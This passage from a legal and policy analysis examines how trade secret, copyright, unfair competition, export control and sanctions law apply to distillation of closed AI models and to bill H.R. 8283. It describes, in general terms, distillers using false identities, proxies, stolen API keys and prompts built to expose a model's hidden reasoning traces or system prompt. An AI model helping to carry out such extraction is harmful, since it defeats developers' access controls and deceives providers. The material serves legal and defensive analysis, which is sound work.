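| The developer took reasonable measures | Encryption, account bans and the date of each fix | The developer knew of the trick and left it open |
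| The distiller used improper means | False identities, and prompts designed to expose the traces | A reseller did it without telling us |

Anthropic's check against edited conversations exempts older accounts on several models, and a distiller with such an account could argue that Anthropic knowingly left a gap. Anthropic could answer that applying the check to those accounts immediately would have broken honest customers' software, and that trade secret law requires only reasonable measures, which don't have to include every possible one.

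The developer wouldn't need to prove that the distiller trained a model on the traces, since acquiring a secret by improper means is enough for liability. Proof of training would matter more for damages, but even with it, the developer might not recover the research costs the distiller saved. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit overturned an award of $285 million for avoided costs, partly because the theft hadn't destroyed the value of the owner's secrets.

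A win could also affect companies that took no part in the distillation. Tishler gives the example of a startup building a product on an open model without knowing that the model's developer distilled it from a closed one. The startup is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. After US agencies publicly named six Chinese developers, a plaintiff could argue that anyone using their models had reason to know, though an accusation without published evidence seems a poor basis for that argument.

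### European law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights should therefore qualify in Europe too, and the same objection applies to treating a model's ordinary answers as trade secrets.

EU and US rules on reverse engineering differ slightly. Under Recital 16, in the Directive's introduction, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless a contract provides otherwise. In the United States, Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking a ban in the terms of service turns reverse engineering into an improper means. European law thus appears to give a developer's contract more weight. But Article 3, in the Directive's operative text, allows people to observe, study and test a product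 that its maker has "made available to the public". A distiller could argue that Claude is such a product, and that a contractual ban matters only for products that aren't generally available. Jenkins sees no obvious reason to treat questioning a public AI service differently from studying other products.

A distiller who uses false accounts may be more likely to face liability in Europe than in the United States. The EU Trade Secrets Directive prohibits acquiring a secret through any conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which is broader than the American list of improper means. The developer still has to show that the distiller obtained a trade secret.

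The Directive also lets courts stop sales of "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known of the theft. This could help a developer act against a European company that sells a Chinese model, without suing in China. It is unclear whether a model that customers use only over the internet counts as "goods".

### Reaching a company abroad

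A US court can hear a trade secret case about conduct in another country if some act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Collecting damages is harder. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola Solutions $764.6 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers who took thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 a judge temporarily banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day because it was pursuing a lawsuit in China that could have undermined the American case. Hytera withdrew the Chinese lawsuit, but an AI developer with no American sales or property would have had less reason to do so.

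The government can act without a lawsuit under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act requires sanctions on foreign people and companies that the president identifies as responsible for "significant" theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or economic stability, as Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024) explains. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the government first used this power on February 24, 2026, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two of his companies.

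On October 19, the State Department used the Act in Ding's case to sanction his company Zhisuan, the startup program MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The measures against several of them, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freeze their property under U.S. jurisdiction, ban almost all dealings with them except imports of goods, and cut them off from bank payments and foreign exchange that the United States controls. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

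The sanctions reach further than the criminal case did. They penalize an investor, MiraclePlus, along with Zhisuan, the company it had given seed money in return for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department also didn't have to show that Ding meant to help China's government, the point on which the espionage charges had failed. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and threatened unspecified measures in response.

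The Act covers only the theft of trade secrets, so using it against distillers would raise the same question as a lawsuit. For that reason, Just Security recommends starting with other sanctions. The government would have a stronger case with evidence that a distiller had obtained hidden traces than with a count of ordinary answers. Sokhansanj fears that if officials treat distillation itself as trade secret theft, the idea will eventually spread to private lawsuits. A developer suing a small American competitor could then cite the government's sanctions, even if no judge had ruled that a model's answers can be secret.

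## Copyright, patents and unfair competition

American developers probably own no copyright in their models' weights or answers. If they did, copyright would help where trade secret law and contracts fail, because it continues after publication and applies to people who have no contract with the developer. A developer could then sue people who downloaded leaked weights, or a company that bought transcripts from a reseller. Patents rarely help either, but a Chinese court has protected a copied AI model under unfair competition law.

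### Copyright in the weights

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone directory, because hard work alone doesn't create a copyright. Spending money on training therefore doesn't give developers a copyright.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that model weights are largely uncopyrightable. Engineers choose the training data, write the training software and set the model's size, but no person decides the value of any weight. The software starts with random weights and adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Henderson and Lemley add that courts could see weights as purely functional, since they amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the copyright statute excludes procedures.

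No American court is known to have decided whether engineers can claim authorship of a model's weights. A developer could compare them to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture although the camera records it. But a photographer can roughly foresee the picture, while the engineers can't foresee the weights and don't care what they are as long as the model works.

People other than the developer may own copyrights in what the weights contain. Some models can reproduce passages from their training data, which is evidence that the weights store those passages in some form. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a novel, making the model and downloading its weights to a company's server both infringe the novelist's copyright unless fair use permits them. Someone who stole such a model could therefore infringe the novelist's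 copyright without infringing any held by the developer.

The European Union has a separate right for databases, which requires investment but no creativity. For 15 years, it lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could protect a model's weights, including those of a fine-tuned version.

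The argument has several weaknesses. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that only investment in finding and checking existing data counts toward protection, not investment in creating new data. The right belongs to makers based in the EU, so it might help the French developer Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic, at least for models they train in the United States. Even if the right covered weights, distillation wouldn't infringe it, because a distiller doesn't extract them.

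### Who owns the answers

American law is clearer about text or pictures that an AI makes without a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for a copyright in a picture made by the "Creativity Machine", an AI he had built, and wanted the machine named as the author (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2025 that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, on March 2, 2026, but it could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

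Thaler's claim was unusually easy to reject because he said the machine had made the picture on its own, whereas most people tell an AI what they want. The US Copyright Office addressed their situation in a January 2025 report, summarized in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). It concluded that a person can own the copyright in an AI's output if their own work is visible in it, or if they creatively arrange or modify it. Writing a prompt isn't enough. The Office based this on "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so its view could change if prompts come to give people more control, and courts don't have to follow it.

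A developer does not gain copyright in a work because its model helped produce it. If a novelist asks Claude to correct the spelling in a chapter, the novelist still owns the copyright in the chapter. If someone asks for a proof and Claude writes all of it, probably nobody owns the copyright in the text. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court did recognise copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion, but it held that the author was the man who had used the model, not the model's designer.

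Jenkins notes that even where an output is original enough for copyright, the provider's terms normally transfer that copyright to the user. Newman and Sawicki observe that providers can settle such questions in their terms while scholars and policymakers are still debating them. These terms can transfer only rights that exist. But in a distillation campaign the distiller is the user, so the developer may have given any copyright in the outputs to the company it wants to sue, unless its terms make the transfer conditional on following the rules.

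The reseller's other customers may have a better claim. A programmer who pastes original code into a chat usually owns the copyright in that code or works for a company that does. If the reseller sells the transcript and an AI developer trains on it, the copyright owner could sue both, though the AI developer would probably argue fair use.

### Imitating a model's behavior

A student model mainly learns how its teacher solves problems, and copyright doesn't protect methods. Monash Lens compares distillation to the copying in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), where an appeals court held that a rival could copy a spreadsheet program's menu structure because it was a "method of operation". Courts also allowed reverse engineering in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). In both cases, a company had copied a rival's software to learn how it worked, then sold its own compatible product.

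A distiller copies less than those companies did, because it never gets the teacher's software. But distillers save millions of answers word for word, and their models may memorize some of them, so Monash Lens goes too far in saying that distillation copies "behaviour, not text". Copying the answers doesn't infringe copyright if nobody owns them, but it could if an answer contains text that a person wrote, such as a page from a novel or the developer's own system prompt.

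American courts have settled that copyright requires a human author and doesn't cover methods. No court is known to have applied these rules to distillation.

### Breaking a digital lock

Developers might also use section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 with the piracy of DVDs and software in mind. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or offering tools or services for doing so. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that for measures that only prevent copying, the statute bans trafficking in circumvention tools but not using them.

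The possible damages are very large, between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted one act for each of the almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June, the total would be roughly $5 million to $62 million. If it counted all 28.8 million exchanges, the minimum would be

$$28{,}800{,}000\times\$200=\$5.76\text{ billion},$$

or 10,000 times the illustrative limit on Anthropic's contract claim.

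Google has tried this approach against SerpApi, a small company that sells Google's search results. Google's SearchGuard system gives unfamiliar browsers a small programming task that an ordinary browser completes without the user noticing. SerpApi allegedly disguised its software as human users and shared one completed task with many other browsers. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted in July 2026 that this could be circumvention, but permanently dismissed the claims about results with no copyrighted content. She let Google refile its claims about licensed material, such as pictures, if it could show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard.

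Google tried again and lost in November. Google had named four sources of permission, including its license from Reddit, and the judge rejected them all, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to try once more and did not rule that the scraping was lawful, as Schwartz (2026) emphasizes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

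Reddit has done better with a claim about the same system. It sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a New York court let the main section 1201 claims proceed. The court found that excerpts several sentences long could be original enough for copyright and that Reddit had plausibly authorized SearchGuard. It rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard couldn't control access to posts that any human could read, comparing the system to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents but not other visitors.

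A distiller who gets past Anthropic's regional blocks with proxies and false identities does much the same as SerpApi allegedly did. Anthropic would have more trouble identifying a copyrighted work that the blocks protect. Its best lock is the encryption on Claude's reasoning traces, but the traces have no human author. Claude's answers might contain an author's work, but to rely on that, Anthropic would need the author's permission for the lock, and its argument would help authors who say that AI models contain their books. Google has a similar problem, because its case depends on its results containing other people's work. Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner", Novaknown reports.

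A developer could point instead to the software that runs its model, which copyright can protect. The distiller uses this software without seeing it. A printer maker and a maker of garage door openers each argued that rivals had circumvented locks on the software in their machines, and both lost on appeal in 2004. Henderson and Lemley think section 1201 is unlikely to help AI developers. A claim over a stolen system prompt might be stronger, because a person usually writes the prompt and the developer owns it. But a court would have to accept that training a model to keep its prompt secret counts as a lock.

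AI developers also have reason to fear a broad reading of section 1201, because others are using it against them. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that OpenAI circumvented YouTube's access restrictions. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher" to hinder downloads, and Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists several courts that have let claims about it go forward. In one of these cases, *Cordova v. Huneault*, the court thought it didn't matter that anyone could watch the videos. In *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, McCarthy (2026) sees that decision as part of a trend in which section 1201 displaces ordinary copyright law for public material.

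In December 2025, OpenAI won a narrower ruling against the publisher Ziff Davis, which had complained that OpenAI's software ignored robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away. Judge Stein ruled that ignoring the file isn't circumvention, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). By the same reasoning, a distiller who disregards a developer's terms but doesn't get past a technical barrier probably doesn't violate section 1201.

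### Patents

Patents protect inventions, including technical processes, and a company can infringe one without copying anything. A developer could patent a model's architecture or training method, but a distiller sees neither and can build its student model differently. Jenkins points out that the developer would probably have to prove that the student's internal design falls within the patent, not just that the student behaves like the teacher. Sokhansanj notes that the leading developers haven't accused distillers of patent infringement.

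A patent on distillation itself would fit better. Jenkins says that Google and others own such patents but Anthropic doesn't. The owner would still have to show that the distiller used the exact patented process, and a US patent generally doesn't cover training done in China. Such a patent would also cover authorized distillation, such as developers distilling their own models.

Developers also have a reason not to patent their best methods. As Monash Lens explains, an applicant must describe the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it. The patent then expires, normally 20 years after the application, while a trade secret can last as long as the developer keeps the method secret. A developer who expects a training method to be out of date in two years gains little by publishing it.

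### The Beijing ruling

Unfair competition law can protect a business's investment where copyright doesn't. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court applied it in a dispute over an AI effect in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that turned users' photos and videos into animated characters in real time. Douyin had trained the underlying model on characters hand-drawn by artists and on matching real-life images. A company called Yiruike then added a similar effect to its app, B612.

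National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court compared the two models and found their architecture and some of their internal data "highly identical". Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The court concluded that Yiruike had directly used Douyin's architecture and parameters without permission.

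The court refused to protect the model under copyright law but upheld an earlier decision for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to compete honestly. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained income and a market advantage from it, which gave Douyin a "competitive interest" in the architecture and parameters. It also found that Yiruike had violated the AI industry's accepted business ethics and harmed Douyin, consumers and the market. According to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025), no Chinese court had protected a model's structure and parameters in this way before.

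The ruling would be useful against someone who runs stolen weights in China, but it doesn't clearly cover distillation. A student model has its own weights, so a comparison like the one in the Douyin case would show no match. The developer would have to persuade a court that a developer's competitive interest includes its model's abilities. The court's point about investment supports that argument, though the court also emphasized direct use of the parameters.

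The distiller could also argue that training on other models' answers is accepted practice, as China's government says. The developer's best reply would be that using false accounts and stolen keys is not accepted practice. A revision of the law, in force since October 2025, may help the developer because it forbids businesses to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Whether a model's answers count as such data is another question that no court is known to have decided.

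American developers would have more trouble using unfair competition law at home. The judge in the Reddit case dismissed Reddit's unfair competition claim because federal copyright law overrode it. In 1918, the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a rival's fresh reports, but later courts have mostly limited that decision to information that loses its value within hours or days.

### The charge of a double standard

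Developers defend training on books and websites as fair use, yet they forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. Jenkins finds Anthropic's complaint about distillers "markedly similar" to authors' and artists' complaints about AI developers. Authors have a stronger copyright claim, however, because they own copyrights in their books, while developers probably own none in their models' answers. If nobody owns those answers, distillers who train on them don't need the fair use defense that developers need to train on novels.

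Anthropic replies that it objects to how distillers get the text, not to distillation itself. It also complains that competitors acquire its model's abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

How a developer obtains text can matter legally. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling supports Anthropic's distinction between lawful and unlawful access, but the judge also found that Anthropic itself had obtained books unlawfully. If the claims about YouTube are true, OpenAI also obtained text unlawfully.

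The distinction doesn't justify the whole ban, because developers' terms also forbid distillation by customers who pay and give their real names. Against those customers, a developer has to argue that the copy unfairly competes with the original. Many authors make the same argument about AI models that can produce cheap substitutes for their books. A developer could answer that a student model replaces its teacher much more directly than a chatbot replaces a novel. That is often true, but it is less convincing when the author writes summaries or stock articles. These objections to the ban wouldn't excuse a distiller who uses a stolen API key.

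### A new right in model outputs

A legislature could give developers the protection that existing law doesn't, by creating a right to stop others from training on their models' answers. The main argument for it is again that imitation weakens the incentive to pay for research. Unlike a contract, the right would bind a company that bought transcripts from a reseller. Legislators could limit it to large-scale training of competing models and have it expire after a few years.

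Sokhansanj opposes any such right. He argues that it would let developers control text they didn't write, hinder legitimate open models and concentrate power in a few companies. Those companies have themselves learned from open-source software, published research and their users' data, and their lead would grow if they could keep doing so while stopping others from learning from their models.

The right would also be hard to apply. People publish large amounts of AI-written text without labeling it, so a developer who trained on the open web might break the law without knowing it. A watermark could identify some of this text, but it wouldn't show which uses the owner had permitted. The EU's database right also gives reason to doubt the economic argument. The European Commission reviewed that right in 2005, nine years after its adoption, and found no proof that it had led companies to produce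 more databases.

A narrower law could forbid training on answers only if they were obtained through fraud or stolen credentials. It would not affect honest researchers or paying customers, and it could apply to a company that knowingly bought such answers from a reseller. Sokhansanj would rather have the government pursue the false accounts and evasion directly, without treating the answers as property. The choice between these approaches matters most for companies that only buy finished transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did.

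## Export controls, sanctions and government action

A developer that sues has to find the distiller, prove its case and collect any damages. The US government can act without going to court or showing that anyone owns a model's answers. It can stop a company from buying American chips, using American banks or dealing with American customers. It has often done this to Chinese technology companies, but it isn't publicly known to have done it to any of them for distillation.

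### Why exporting weights differs from answering a query

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information that someone needs to develop, make or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a license and for which countries. Published information is exempt, but an engineer who emails the unpublished design of an advanced chip to Shanghai has exported it, and so has one who shows it to a visiting Chinese colleague in California.

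Export controls fit model weights fairly well, because weights are a file that the recipient keeps, whereas a customer who queries a model gets only text. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also held since 2009 that letting a foreign customer use a computer over the internet does not count as exporting the computer.

A model's output could need an export license of its own if it contained controlled technology, such as details of a machine for making advanced chips. But nobody needs a license to send a customer abroad the solution to a math problem, or a million such solutions, even if a company can use them to train a rival model.

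### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put model weights on the control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave them the classification number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. It covered the weights of closed models whose training had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a trillion weights would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

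$$6\times10^{12}\times1.7\times10^{13}\approx1.0\times10^{26}.$$

Companies would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some recipients. The rule also covered certain weights produced outside the United States with equipment based on American technology. Open models were exempt because anyone can already download them.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026), a legal decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have reported to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule, but this didn't restart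 enforcement.

BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including 4E091, and no classification now singles out the weights of frontier models. A developer can place unpublished weights in most foreign data centers without asking permission. It must still check whether it needs a license before sending them to an embargoed country or a company under special restrictions, or before helping a foreign military use them for certain purposes.

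The loss of 4E091 makes little difference to theft, because thieves would not have applied for a license. The control would mainly have affected where developers stored their own weights. BIS could have required good security as a condition of each license, but developers now decide for themselves how much security a foreign data center needs.

### Renting chips abroad

The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule regulates computing power. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or another third country. On November 15, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, to close that route. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),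 the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses advanced chips according to who will use them, but doesn't license the rental itself. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send the chips to any data center in the world if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will judge each application separately. Online shops and social media companies can still use the chips to recommend products and posts.

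A data center that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive also needs a license for that change of use. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls some of the government's statements about these earlier arrangements contestable.

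Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Shipments to American companies' own data centers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

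$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times16}\approx758\ \text{H100s}.$$

Data centers count together if they are linked to work as one. A company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would have trouble training one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

### How far distillation can replace chips

Chip export controls are relevant to distillation because a company short of chips can save computing by training on the answers of a rival's model. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, calls this a loophole in the controls. Anthropic, for example, pays for the computing used to train Claude and to generate each answer, and a distiller who collects those answers benefits from that computing without owning the chips.

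The size of the saving depends on the stage of development. The table is for a student model with 70 billion weights and 758 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which together perform about $3\times10^{17}$ operations per second. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third as many as training on it.

| Task | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | $6.3\times10^{24}$ | 8 months |
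| Having it solve 2 million problems itself, at 100 attempts each | $1.4\times10^{23}$ | 5 days |
| Fine-tuning it on 2 million solutions of 5,000 tokens each | $4.2\times10^{21}$ | 4 hours |

A developer that collects the 2 million solutions from a stronger model can skip the second task, which takes 33 times as much computing as the fine-tuning. In practice the gap is wider, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. If the developer's own model can't solve the problems at all, more attempts won't help, and the stronger model's solutions replace research that the developer may not know how to do.

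But the answers don't replace the student model's initial training, which takes by far the most computing. A small company can start from an open model, but a company that wants to release a larger and better base model than any yet published needs the chips. At this rate, training a model at the old threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would take more than ten years.

The November rule does little to restrict fine-tuning on collected answers, because a Chinese company could do it in an afternoon on fewer rented chips than the threshold. The rule will restrict companies most when they want to train a new base model or run long reinforcement learning.

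Supporters of chip controls draw different conclusions from this. FDD Action treats distillation as a way around the controls, which implies that tighter chip rules will make distillation more attractive. Anthropic argued in February that chip controls also limit distillation, because a company needs chips to use the answers it collects. Both effects are real, since collected answers replace some of the computing late in development, and more computing lets a company make better use of them. A government that restricts only chips should expect more attempts at distillation from companies that already have a good base model.

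### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The delays described earlier, which Reuters reported on November 26, 2026, are the closest thing to a test of this. The report's claims are easy to conflate because the story covered both safeguards against distillation and the new chip rule.

| Developer | Effect | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly better safeguards against distillation | Happened |
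| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 | The new chip restrictions | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Losing its computing capacity abroad | Forecast |

The chip rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the missed November date. It took effect on November 19, and data centers with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a license. So the only delay so far is one that a source attributed in part to the developers' own defenses, and nobody has said how much of it those defenses caused.

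Moonshot's forecast is better evidence of how much chips matter. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation, yet Moonshot expects the time between its releases to at least double without its rented computing capacity. If answers collected from another company's model could fully replace chips, losing the chips would matter much less. The forecast could be too pessimistic if Moonshot gets licenses or finds chips in China. Moonshot also has a reason to tell regulators and investors that the rule will hurt it.

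### The April 2026 memorandum

Kratsios's White House memorandum, dated April 23, 2026 and numbered NSTM-4, set out the administration's policy on distillation. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies and gave the government four jobs:

1. Tell American AI companies what it knows about large foreign distillation campaigns, including who runs them and how.
2. Help the companies coordinate their defenses.
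3. Work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping the campaigns.
4. Look into ways of holding the foreign actors accountable.

The first three commitments are about information, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI carried out part of them in their September advisory, which named companies and recommended defenses. The fourth is only to explore penalties. A memorandum can't create a new offense, so any penalty has to come from an existing law or a new one. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the memorandum in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* and promised to keep working on legislation.

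### Companies already on the Entity List

The Entity List is the existing penalty that politicians mention most. It names foreign companies and institutions that exporters need a license to supply, usually for everything the regulations cover, not just items on the control list. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury sit on the End-User Review Committee, which can add a company by majority vote if it considers the company a risk to national security or foreign policy. The committee could probably list a distiller on that ground without a new law.

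The US government apparently hasn't used sanctions or the Entity List against Chinese developers for distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion article in a student magazine, still called for the government to use the Entity List this way. The October sanctions over Linwei Ding's thefts concerned documents taken from Google, not answers from a model.

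Two of the seven developers that Anthropic accused were already on the Commerce Department's Entity List for other reasons. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. If Anthropic's allegations are true, neither listing prevented the conduct.

This is partly because an Entity listing restricts what Americans may send to a company, and a distiller gets its answers under someone else's name. An American developer that knowingly explained engineering problems to Zhipu might need a license, since the explanations could count as technology, but a developer that thinks it is answering a customer in Singapore doesn't know it's dealing with Zhipu. Listing can still hurt a distiller by making chips, software and foreign partners harder to get, though Zhipu has kept releasing strong models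 since it was listed.

### What the proposed Act would do

On April 15, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill specifically to address distillation, with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would require the government to identify foreign distillers, name them publicly and consider penalties.

**The definition.** The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

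1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorized credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs for another AI model.

Investigators may infer the purpose of the queries from their number and pattern, the use of coordinated accounts, a focus on particular abilities, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider has expressly allowed, doesn't count.

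The bill would protect only closed models with American owners, which excludes Mistral's closed models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b. It also applies to foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to get around regional restrictions. It exempts services that only help people in countries such as China reach the internet for free expression, so most VPN providers should be exempt.

The definition covers querying, so a company that only buys finished transcripts may fall outside it. SenseTime would be such a company if it did no more than Anthropic alleges. The government could still reach a buyer that had directed the reseller to collect the answers.

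Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of state would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or run account networks. The assessment would also cover their methods, any help from foreign governments, the number of attempts over two calendar years and the harm done. American developers could choose to take part. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days of enactment, with updates for three years.

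**The public list.** The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and companies that conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The department couldn't reveal a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. This would protect the developer's detection methods, but a listed company might not get the evidence it needs to answer the charge. The clause on the list provides no hearing or appeal.

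The End-User Review Committee would have to vote within 210 days of enactment on whether to add to the Entity List distillers, account resellers and companies in which they own at least half. Read literally, this requirement covers only those identified for attacks that occur after the assessment is finished. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only attacks in the next 30 days would count. The campaigns already attributed to Alibaba would not by themselves require a vote, though the committee could hold one. The drafters may not have intended the requirement to be so narrow.

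The president could, but would not have to, impose **blocking sanctions** that freeze a distiller's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. This clause covers past attacks as well as later ones. It has exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid, UN obligations and intelligence work.

Blocking sanctions would hurt some companies far more than others. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has customers around the world, so sanctions would badly hurt both the company and its American shareholders. A private company that earns its money in China and publishes its model weights for free has much less that American sanctions could reach.

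### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, a day before the White House memorandum. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*, the committee also passed bills to ban sales of essential chipmaking equipment to China and to reward people who report export control violations. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

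On June 16, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one heading for a vote in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) kept the definition and the penalties but gave the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department. This made sense because Commerce runs the Entity List and, under the original bill, would have consulted the companies and reported the results of the State Department's assessment. The amendment repeated the odd wording about attacks after the assessment.

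Congress had not passed the Act by mid-November, when Hansen was urging it to, and nothing suggests that it has become law since. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for government and industry, develop guidance on defending against distillation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor called staying ahead "incredibly expensive" for American companies and said distillation rewards stealing over innovation. That bill would carry fewer risks than H.R. 8283, since guidance can't wrongly punish anyone, but it would also deter distillers less.

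On November 20, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models that recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". The chairmen who signed its foreword compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later paid billions to remove. Sanctions on distillers wouldn't fix the lack of an American open model that matches Chinese ones on price and performance, which the report blames for the spread of Chinese open models.

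### Objections to the bill

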